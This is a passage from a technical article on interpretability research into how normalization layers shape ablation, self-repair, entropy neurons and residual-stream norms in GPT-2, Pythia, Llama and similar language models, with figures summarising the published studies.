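To check this, Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-160M, a small open model, on one million tokens of The Pile, its training data. They chose one head in the last attention layer that shows the effect well and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), S/S′ was above one on 90.66% of these tokens. The share was 98.75% when they used the head's average output instead, and 100% when they used zero. These results show that the effect can be very regular, but they don't show that it usually is, because they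 come from one hand-picked head on the tokens where it mattered most.

Pythia models compute each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so when a researcher ablates a head in the last layer, no other component can respond and any self-repair must come from the final normalization. For one head in that layer, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping. An analyst who saw only the ablation in which the normalization denominator was free to change could conclude that this head was harmful.

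### How much of self-repair comes from normalization

For heads in earlier layers, which have components after them, Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair into changes in later heads' direct effects, changes in later MLPs' direct effects, and a remainder that they assigned to the final normalization. They did this for several Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B, using one million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for Llama-7B. Normalization had a clear effect in the later layers.

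The size of the effect is harder to determine. They estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, though strictly this figure is a share of a head's direct effect, not of the self-repair. They took the tokens on which a head had its largest direct effects, divided the repair through normalization by the direct effect on each one, limited each result to between 0 and 100%, and then averaged. The averages were around 30% in many layers of most models.

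The clipping also makes the 30% average ambiguous. If normalization restored three times the direct effect on 30% of tokens and made things worse on the rest, the clipped average would also be 30%. Rushing and Nanda note that their figure could partly reflect such a mixture, though without clipping the averages were too extreme to interpret. They ask readers to treat 30% as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

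Self-repair as a whole is just as noisy. The model can compensate almost fully for the ablation of a head on one token and hardly at all for the same head on another. For some heads, the direct effect on a token is a poor predictor of how far the logit will move after ablation. On some tokens the repair is larger than the original effect, and the model does better without the head.

Much of the remaining repair comes from later neurons that were already partly cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Unlike repair by normalization, this repair requires a later component to respond, and freezing the final denominator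 does not remove it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the norm of the residual stream most, or freezing normalization while ablating. Freezing gives a cleaner estimate of what a head contributes, but only a run in which normalization can adjust shows how the network would behave without that head. A paper on circuits should ideally report both results.

### Repeating the test on other circuits and newer models

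*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied the comparison to the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Three heads in this circuit copy the correct name to the output, and eight documented backup heads compensate when those three are removed. Removing them raised the backups' combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

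Their method searches for backup heads by measuring which heads matter more once the main heads are removed. When the normalization denominators were free to change, a true backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Fixing all denominators at their normal values raised this to 98.3%. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. In this circuit, the free denominators mainly inflated the importance of heads that were not doing any repair.

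In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split repair on the same task exactly into contributions from the model's components and from the final normalization. They set the outputs of name-copying heads to zero and measured the correct name's lead. They then calculated how much of the loss the remaining components made up for, using the normal run's denominator for every component. The rest of the repair comes from the final normalization.

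In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally lower the answer's logit now lowered it less, which accounted for 0.32, and the other heads and the MLPs contributed 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. Normalization's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, however many heads were removed, and it became slightly negative beyond about 140 heads, adding to the damage.

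They also compared six Pythia models after removing contributions of roughly equal size:

| Model | Contribution removed (logits) | Total repair | Repair through final normalization | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.120 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 1.021 | 0.045 | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.028 | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.412 | 0.065 | 16% |
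| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.009 | 3% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 18% |

The amounts are small, and the share shows no clear trend with model size. The 12-billion-parameter model has the highest share of the six, but only because the other kinds of repair have shrunk so much at that size.

All of these shares are below 30%, but part of the gap probably comes from the choice of score. Repair by normalization is proportional to the quantity being scored. Gupta and colleagues score the difference between two plausible names, which is about 4 logits in these models. Rushing and Nanda score the correct token's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. That quantity can be considerably larger, so the same 2% change in the denominator would produce more repair on their measure.

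Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give the lowest estimate, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of the verdict. They then replaced these neurons' activations with values from the opposite kind of statement. Some later neurons that had opposed the verdict now opposed it less or began to support it. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling by the final normalization could explain at most 4.5% of this shift for the neurons checked, and in half of the checks it pushed in the opposite direction to the shift.

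This is good evidence that normalization doesn't create those neurons' response. It is weaker evidence about self-repair after an ordinary ablation, for two reasons. First, swapping in the opposite value doesn't delete anything, so the stream doesn't have to shrink. On true statements it grew in Gemma and Qwen under the strongest interventions, and S/S′ fell to 0.926 and 0.890. Ahmad and colleagues note this and recommend keeping the frozen-denominator control whenever an experiment removes a component. Second, their bound covers only how much rescaling inflates a single neuron's measured contribution, while most of the repair in the derivation above comes from rescaling the entire logit.

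None of these newer studies repeats the measurement over a million tokens of ordinary text. In larger models on narrow tasks, normalization explains some self-repair, but usually much less than later heads and MLPs do.

### Entropy neurons and the directions the unembedding ignores

In self-repair, the change in the denominator looks like a by-product of the ablation. Some neurons seem to have learned to change it.

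Researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights and should shrink useless ones. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how these neurons, called entropy neurons, work.

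They first looked for neurons with large output weights whose effect is nearly the same on every token. For a neuron with output weights w, they computed

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (w · u_t) / (‖w‖ ‖u_t‖)

where u_t is the unembedding vector of token t. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so a neuron with a low LogitVar can do little to the probabilities directly.

The next step was to find which directions these neurons write to. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the 768 channels of GPT-2 Small's residual stream into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of W_U finds 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and gives each a singular value, which is the length of the logit vector that one unit in that direction produces. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so the model can write a large vector along the last dozen directions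 and hardly change any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the "effective" null space of the unembedding because their singular values are tiny but not exactly zero.

The measure ρ is the length of the part of w that lies in this space, divided by the full length of w:

ρ = ‖P₀w‖ / ‖w‖

P₀ projects a vector onto the k directions with the smallest singular values. k is 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40 for Llama 2 7B, or about 1% of Llama's channels. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768) = 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, so their ρ is close to 1.

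A four-channel model with RMSNorm and a two-token vocabulary shows what such a neuron can do. The learned scale is 1, and the unembedding reads the first token's logit from the first channel and the second token's from the second, ignoring the other two channels. If the final residual stream is (3, 1, 0, 0), the denominator is √(10/4) ≈ 1.58, the logits are 1.90 and 0.63, and the first token gets a probability of 0.78.

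Now a neuron adds 4 to the third channel. The stream becomes (3, 1, 4, 0) and the denominator rises to √(26/4) ≈ 2.55. The logits fall to 1.18 and 0.39. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 0.69, the same effect as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to about 1.61.

In the frozen test, the denominator stays at 1.58 whether or not the neuron is active, so the logits stay at 1.90 and 0.63 and the probability at 0.78. The test shows no effect, and direct logit attribution also scores the neuron zero on both tokens.

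### Testing the entropy neurons

For real neurons, Stolfo and colleagues set the activation to its average over a dataset and measured how far the model's loss moved, either up or down. They did this with the final denominator free, which gives what they call the total effect, and with it frozen, which gives what they call the direct effect. The share that passes through normalization is then

1 − (direct effect / total effect)

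One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the normalization denominator made no significant difference to the random neurons' effects. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. The neurons with a high ρ, meaning that much of their output weight lies in the unembedding's effective null space, also had the largest shares of their effect passing through normalization. Baroni and colleagues, who call these neurons "confidence neurons", reached the same conclusion by comparing versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm.

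The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, but its strength varied. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect would still appear with the denominator frozen. The formula compares averages of absolute changes, so these figures are better for ranking neurons than as exact shares.

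Training choices may explain some of this variation. Two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the version trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, but they did not test the other differences across the wider set of models.

They also tested one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small on individual tokens, comparing the model's loss with and without the neuron's activation capped at its average. The neuron acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one text, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron became active and reduced the loss when another token followed. An analysis of how the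 model chose its answer could safely omit this neuron, but an explanation of the model's confidence, including one meant for a safety argument, would need to include it.

### Entropy neurons in repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can predict what comes next with high confidence by looking up what followed the first time. Researchers call this induction, and they call the attention heads that do the lookup induction heads.

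Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text to make 200-token sequences. In the second half, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers capped the hedging neuron's activation at its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%. Without the rise in this neuron's activation, the model would be far more confident that the repetition will continue.

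The effect was weaker in natural text. In 1,000 passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20%.

To find out what activates the neuron, the researchers then forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text. Doing this to the strongest head alone cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to roughly 4, and adding the other two brought it close to its level before the repetition began. Changing comparable heads that do not perform induction had little effect.

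In a further test, the researchers replaced the strongest head's output with its own average over the repeated half. This removes information about which token to copy but keeps whatever the output has in common across repeated text. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so it seems to respond to the repetition itself, regardless of the words. For most of the entropy neurons, this signal probably travels through later MLPs and at least one later head, since the induction heads' direct contributions to them were small or in the wrong direction. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

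These experiments measured the neuron's total effect, so the role of normalization in repeated text is an inference from the frozen test on ordinary text. Running the frozen test on the repeated sequences would show whether that inference is correct.

### Token frequency neurons

Some neurons regulate confidence without working through the denominator. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training data. Those frequencies are a reasonable fallback when the model has little other basis for predicting the next token.

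The test for token frequency neurons follows the same logic as freezing the denominator, but it holds fixed the part of the logits that lies along the direction of the log token frequencies. After ablating a neuron, the researchers restored this part and checked how much of the neuron's effect disappeared. They found token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M and 1B and in GPT-2 Small. One in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens, which brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. These neurons change the logits directly, so their effect remains when the denominator is frozen.

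### Entropy neurons after 2024

Later studies found similar structures in newer models, but they seldom repeated the whole test. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined SAE features near the end of Gemma 2 2B. Very few of them point mainly into the null space of the unembedding, but ablating some of those few changed the model's entropy far more than ablating random features did, and one had a particularly large effect. A follow-up intervention reduced these changes, which the paper interprets as a sign that they pass through RMSNorm. Other features in the same space had almost no effect on entropy, so a high projection onto the null space is a reason to run the test but not a substitute for it.

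*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that they cannot account for the difference in confidence. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because the comparison covers only weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still fire more or less often after the rest of the network has changed. A proper test would compare the neurons' activations, and then their free and frozen effects, in both models.

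*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned. It selected entropy neurons in several models by LogitVar and ρ, set them to their average activation, and counted how often the model switched between the prompt's answer and the one it had learned. If the model always picks its most likely token, changing the final denominator alone cannot cause such a switch, apart from the small influence of a bias, because the order of the logits stays the same. Under that rule, any switches would have to come mostly from the neurons' direct effects on the logits, which would remain if the denominator were frozen.

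## Removing normalization to see what depended on it

Freezing the normalization denominator tests one component at a time, so it misses effects nobody thought to look for. Removing normalization tests every component at once. If a model divides by the same constant at every token of every text, no component can act through the denominator, and any behaviour that relied on it must fail or be produced another way.

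GPT-2 stops working when constants replace all its normalization denominators, so researchers have to retrain it and then compare two models with different weights. Removal therefore shows only whether a similar model can work without the denominators, whereas a freezing test shows whether a particular model uses them.

### Replacing the denominators with constants

Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 Small in 2024, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace each LayerNorm with

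FakeLN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ̄) ⊙ γ + β

which differs from LayerNorm only in σ̄, a fixed average of the standard deviations. The whole operation is now linear apart from a constant, and it folds completely into the next layer's weights.

The researchers replace the normalizations one at a time while the model trains on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Heimersheim had found the value path more sensitive, so they split the normalization before each attention layer into one copy that feeds the queries and keys and another that feeds the values. GPT-2 Small therefore has 37 normalizations to remove, three in each of its 12 layers and one at the end.

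The schedule for GPT-2 Small removes the first MLP's normalization at training step 20, then moves up one layer every two steps. It next removes the query–key copies at the same pace, then the value copies at three-step intervals, and the final normalization at step 104. The loss usually jumps after a removal, and the gap before the next one lets the model recover. Training ends at step 300, after about 157 million tokens. GPT-2 XL needs 145 removals, 800 steps and about 413 million tokens.

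Heimersheim computed the constants in advance and gave the first token and the end-of-text marker a separate, larger one, which he phased out last. Baroni and colleagues instead recompute the average during training and fix it at the moment of removal. They also add a second loss that evens out the residual stream's standard deviation across tokens:

L_aux = λ · average over all tokens of (σ − σ̂)²

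Here σ is the standard deviation at one token, measured just before the final normalization, and σ̂ is its average over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. The loss pulls the unusually long first-token vectors towards the length of the others. An early version of the procedure, which lacked this loss, worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Even with the loss, some runs failed because the gradients exploded, most often while the value copies were being removed.

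As a control, the researchers fine-tuned each original model for the same number of steps with normalization left in place. This separates the effect of removing normalization from the effect of more training on web text, though imperfectly, because the control wasn't trained with the second loss.

### How much the loss rises

The table shows how much higher the loss is without normalization than in the fine-tuned control. The Pile is a broader collection than OpenWebText and includes source code and legal documents. The filtered version drops every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

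| Model | Control's loss on OpenWebText | Increase on OpenWebText | Increase on the filtered Pile | Increase on the full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

The paper reports larger increases on the filtered Pile, between 0.025 and 0.096, because it compares each model with the best baseline. On that dataset, the best baseline is always the original GPT-2, which did not have the extra training on web text.

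Whether this increase in loss counts as small depends on what the model is for. Heimersheim's best model had a loss 0.05 higher on the Pile than its control, which he estimated to be like replacing a 117-million-parameter model with a 93-million-parameter one. He would not expect a company to accept that in a product, but the model is still perfectly usable for research on how language models work. In experiments by Baroni and colleagues, longer training did not close the gap, so normalization seems to give a small, lasting benefit.

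The last two columns show that removing normalization degrades the two larger models less than the two smaller ones on familiar kinds of text, but on the full Pile the degradation grows with every step in model size.

### GPT-2 XL's failure on three sequences

Without normalization, GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130.2 on the full Pile. Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and the two models' loss distributions are similar up to the 99.9th percentile. Three of the 10,000 sequences account for the difference in mean loss, which works out to an average loss of roughly 400,000 per token in those sequences.

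One of the three texts is a legal opinion and the other two are mostly source code. In each, the loss starts to explode just after a line break, at a token or combination of tokens that OpenWebText lacks, such as a tab or a form feed. It then stays enormous on nearly all the text that follows. In the Go program, for example, the loss is still in the thousands or higher after dozens more tokens.

The final LayerNorm would have made losses of this size practically impossible. It gives every vector of d channels a length of about √d, or 40 in GPT-2 XL, before the learned scale. With that scale folded into the unembedding vector u_t of token t, and leaving out the constant bias,

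|logit of t| ≤ √d · ‖u_t‖

With normalization, which limits the loss, a loss of 400,000 would require unembedding vectors thousands of units long. Without normalization, that limit is gone. A vector that is ten times too long enters the next layer at that length, and the error can grow through 48 layers. This plausibly explains the failure, though Baroni and colleagues did not trace it through the network.

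A later experiment shows that the collapse is not inevitable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the normalizations together:

output = β + g · ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + (1 − g) · c · (x − μ) ⊙ γ̃

The gate g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning, c is a constant fitted before g starts to fall, and γ̃ is a new learned scale. With every normalization removed, the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile.

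That is still 0.18 above the control, although the same model is only 0.02 above it on the filtered Pile. So the gap from removing normalization is about ten times as large when unfamiliar tokens are included, even in a model that doesn't break down. Some of these tokens are common. Tabs, the most frequent of the filtered tokens, occur over four million times in the million Pile samples that Baroni and colleagues counted.

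### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution differs from the true direct effect by 49% in the original GPT-2 Small, as reported earlier, by 58% in the fine-tuned control, and by exactly 0% in the model without normalization. The gap must be zero without normalization because the logits are then a linear function of the final residual stream, so subtracting a component's output from the stream removes exactly that component's share of the logits.

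The 49% comes from the same rescaling that produces self-repair through the final normalization. The error therefore depends on everything the other components contribute to the logit, not just on the head. An error of 0.1 logits would be minor for a head that adds 2 logits, but it would be twice the contribution of a head that adds 0.05. Baroni and colleagues found no consistent ratio between the error and the size of the effect, which fits this explanation.

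The 49% is an average over all heads for the logit of the correct token, so it shouldn't be read as an error bar on every published attribution. Many circuit studies instead score the difference between two candidate tokens, which cancels any part of the error that both candidates share. Baroni and colleagues did not measure the error for such differences, but a researcher can compute it for any head from the formula for the direct effect.

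### Attribution patching does not improve

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation it tests. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate that uses gradients, so two forward runs and one backward run cover all the activations at once. With f for the score, a for the activation in the run being patched, and a* for its value in the other run,

estimated change in f = ∇f(a) · (a* − a)

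The estimate is accurate when f is nearly linear between a and a*. Researchers had suspected that normalization was a major source of error. Scaling the residual stream doesn't change the next layer's normalized input, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero, and the estimate misses the component of any patch in that direction.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts for indirect object identification, patching the whole residual stream before each layer. Removing normalization did not make the estimate more accurate on average. The estimate's error in the control minus its error in the model without normalization averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

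The errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs. Replacing an entire stream vector is a large change, and any gradient estimate may fail for a change that large. The experiment doesn't show whether normalization matters more when researchers patch single heads or features. For whole-stream patches on this task, though, treating the denominator better would not alone have made attribution patching reliable.

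### First tokens, attention sinks and confidence

In GPT-2 Medium, attention in layer 3 lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to about 3,600. Without normalization, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to the lengths of other tokens' vectors. The second loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss.

Attention sinks mostly survived the removal of normalization. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% (95% CI 53.1–58.1%) in the original model to 45.3% (95% CI 42.0–48.5%) in the model without normalization. Most of these heads evidently don't need an unusually long first-token vector to single that token out.

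Removing normalization disabled entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence by raising the denominator in the final normalization. Replacing the three strongest ones in the original GPT-2 Medium with their average values reduced the entropy of its predictions by over 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and absent in the model without normalization. In that model, the neurons still had large output weights pointing in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so an analyst who looked only at the weights would still classify them as entropy neurons.

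The models also became more confident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034 from what was almost certainly 0.019. The paper prints the original value as 0.0019, which is outside the interval it gives of 0.018 to 0.020.

These figures compare the new model with the original GPT-2 Medium, and some of the difference may come from fine-tuning alone. In GPT-2 XL, for which the paper does give the control's values, fine-tuning had the larger effect on entropy:

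| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Without normalization | 2.381 | 0.025 |

In GPT-2 Small, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in the control brought its entropy to the same level as that of the model without normalization, but a loss difference of about 0.06 remained. That difference is nearly as large as the whole increase in loss on the filtered Pile, so most of GPT-2 Small's drop in accuracy must have a cause other than the missing entropy neurons.

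Kanavalau and colleagues describe a training effect that could contribute to the overconfidence. With a final normalization, lengthening the last residual vector h changes nothing, so training has no reason to lengthen it. Without one, the gradient of the loss ℓ satisfies

∇ℓ · h = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z_y ≤ −(1 − p_y) · m

where z are the logits, p the probabilities, y the correct token, and m > 0 its lead over the next-best logit. The result is negative, so whenever the model's top choice is right, training can reduce the loss just by making h longer and every logit larger. In small models trained on children's stories, the logits did grow rapidly after the researchers removed the final normalization, and a loss that held h near a fixed length largely stopped this.

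The second loss in Baroni and colleagues' procedure keeps tokens close to the current batch average, which can drift upwards. This drift could explain part of the drop in entropy, since larger logits mean more confident predictions. Nobody has tested the connection on the GPT-2 models.

### Interpreting a small increase in loss

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Heimersheim had earlier made the more practical point that freezing LayerNorm's denominator probably doesn't obscure important behaviour. Both based their conclusions on how little the loss rises when LayerNorm is removed.

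Average loss is a poor measure of what depended on normalization, because a model could lose many rare behaviours without a noticeable change in the average. Suppose a behaviour matters at one token in 10,000, and losing it adds 5 to the loss there. The average rises by 0.0005, about a thirtieth of GPT-2 XL's increase on the filtered Pile.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) disabled a small circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 Small that already lacked normalization. The loss on web text rose by about 0.03. On prompts where the model had to choose between a single and a double closing quote, its agreement with the correct answer fell to 93.75%. Removing normalization from GPT-2 XL raised the loss by a similar amount, 0.025, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether the damage was spread thinly over all text or concentrated in a few abilities.

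Fine-tuning also complicates these tests because it can rebuild a function elsewhere in the model. In a model of about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs and retrained the rest. The model recovered its behaviour by bypassing the programs. When he changed the training to make the model rely on the programs, part of the mechanism moved into a later attention head.

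At the scale of GPT-2 Small, however, he found that the model made the right choice on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with the two relevant heads disabled, before any retraining. Most of the backup route already existed, and retraining only completed it. Behaviour that survives a removal may have moved, or may never have depended on the removed part alone. Measuring before retraining can tell these cases apart, but this is nearly useless for normalization, because GPT-2 without its denominators is too broken to show anything specific.

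In the GPT-2 experiments, the lengths of the residual vectors are much more even after retraining than before. This is direct evidence that the attention and MLP weights now do part of what normalization used to do.

Despite these objections, most of GPT-2's computation evidently survives with constant denominators. If its grammar, factual recall and copying had relied heavily on changes in the denominator, a few hundred training steps would hardly have been enough to rebuild them. The retrained models also resemble the originals internally. The same neurons have the entropy-neuron signature, and activation patching on indirect object identification gives similar results layer by layer.

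The reply is convincing for common behaviour that selects the next token, and it supports freezing the normalization denominator in circuits for that behaviour. It is weaker for functions simple enough for the model to relearn quickly, such as keeping vectors at a steady length. It fails for confidence in GPT-2 Medium and for the rare inputs that broke GPT-2 XL, because the experiments found losses in both cases.

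Baroni and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. In a September 2025 workshop version, they wrote that LayerNorm is not essential at inference for comparable performance. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to "these models", which fits the evidence much better.

The released GPT-2 models offer a useful extra test for anyone checking a circuit. If the circuit works the same way in the fine-tuned control and in the version without normalization, it probably doesn't need normalization's denominators to change. If it works only in the control, the cause could be the loss of normalization or the retraining, and the freezing test on the original model can help to decide between them.

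### Attempts on newer models

No published work appears to have removed all normalization from a pretrained language model in a newer family such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Baroni and colleagues report results only for GPT-2 in their paper, and their ICLR slides from April 2026 still list whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)" as an open question.

The closest attempts are smaller or partial. Somani's model is the size of GPT-2 Small but uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Removing all 25 of its LayerNorms raised the loss by 0.0087. That figure may be too low, because the model without LayerNorms trained for 5,000 more steps than the version he compared it with.

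Kanavalau and colleagues trained models that use RMSNorm and RoPE, as many current systems do, and gradually removed the normalization during training. Removing all of it raised the loss by 0.8–1.8%. The models had at most 30 million parameters and were trained only on simple children's stories.

*Pangu Light* (2025) removes some normalization steps from models closer to current scale. The Pangu models normalize both the input and the output of each attention and MLP layer. Late in training, the variance of the values entering the output normalizations stabilizes, and the developers then merge these steps into the neighbouring weights. This can speed up text generation by up to 6% in a 38-billion-parameter model. The input normalizations stay, so later layers still receive a rescaled stream.

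Results from GPT-2 may not carry over to larger modern models. Kanavalau and colleagues note that their experiments don't cover the extreme activations found in those models. A single constant would have to work for both ordinary tokens and a few with far longer vectors, unless retraining could first shrink those vectors, as it did for the first token in GPT-2.

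## Measuring residual-stream norms and choosing the size of an intervention

Layers receive only normalized copies of the residual stream, but the stream's norm still matters because the same layer output changes the stream's direction less when the norm is larger. The norm is usually much larger in late layers than in early ones, so anyone who adds a vector to the stream has to take the norm at that layer into account when choosing the vector's size.

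### Why norms grow with depth

Let x be the stream at one token and u the output that a layer adds to it. The new squared length is

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x · u + ‖u‖²

This is the earlier formula for removing a head's output, but with the sign of the cross term, 2x · u, reversed. If the output is perpendicular to the stream, the cross term is zero and the stream still gets longer. The stream gets shorter only if the cross term is negative and larger in size than the output's squared norm.

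Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, work through a simple case in which every layer adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream. The cross terms average out to zero, so after L layers the squared length is about L and the length is about √L. After 36 layers the length is about 6, so the next layer's output would have to be about that long to match the existing stream.

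If the outputs keep a fixed length but all point the same way, the norm grows in proportion to depth. Exponential growth requires outputs that keep pace with the stream. Suppose each output is q times as long as the stream and has cosine c with it. Then each layer multiplies the norm by

g = √(1 + 2cq + q²)

An output aligned with the stream can be much smaller and still produce this growth. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a perpendicular output has to be 30% as long as the stream, but a parallel one only 4.5%.

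In 2023 Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, an almost fivefold increase. Layer outputs of the measured sizes would have produced far less growth than this if they were perpendicular to the stream and far more if they were parallel to it, so the real outputs must be partly aligned with the stream. The norm grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small and decreased in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

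Normalization hides the stream's length from each layer, so later outputs must grow for some other reason, which lies partly in the weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grew at about the same rate as attention's outputs. When Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLPs random inputs of equal length, the outputs grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43. They guess that a layer can't easily erase old information because it would have to match that information's length in the stream, which normalization hides, and that writing new information slightly larger makes the old information relatively smaller.

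### How much each layer changes the stream

For Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the residual stream it was added to. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

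The direction of the outputs changed at the same depth. Over much of the first half, the outputs had a negative cosine with the stream and so partly erased it. In the second half, they reinforced it. By the formula for g, the stream's norm grows even during partial erasure, as long as q is more than twice the absolute value of the cosine.

A layer with a low ratio can still be important. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the model, later layers' outputs changed little, and skipping it at earlier tokens hardly affected later ones. But the prediction at the current token depended on these layers about as much as on the early ones. A circuit analysis that discarded components with small relative outputs could therefore lose components that help determine the next token.

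Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that norm growth itself weakens late layers. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that a late layer would need. Norms also differ between tokens, and a layer that reads normalized inputs can match them only on average. Their alternative keeps the length ρ separate from the normalized stream x̂. Leaving out a learned rescaling of the layer's output, the update is

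new stream = ρ (x̂ + f⊥(x̂))

where f⊥ is the part of the layer's output perpendicular to x̂. A version that kept the parallel part was unstable, because each layer multiplied the length and the gains compounded. Standard models in their experiments reached norms up to 120 times larger than their norm-agnostic counterparts. The norm-agnostic models trained to a lower loss, with the largest gains in the deepest ones.

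So a transformer can work well without a growing norm. It's less clear whether the growth limits ordinary models' performance, because the new design also controls the size and direction of every update.

### Converting size into an angle

A vector v perpendicular to the stream turns it by

θ = arctan(‖v‖ / ‖x‖)

Adding a vector v of length 10 perpendicular to the residual stream x turns the stream by about 27 degrees if ‖x‖ is 20, and by about 3 degrees if ‖x‖ is 200. If v also has a component along x, the angle is arctan(v⊥ / (‖x‖ + v∥)), where v⊥ and v∥ are the sizes of the perpendicular and parallel components, with v∥ negative if it points against x.

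| Length of added vector ÷ norm of stream | Angle | New norm ÷ old norm | Strength of existing content after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 71% |
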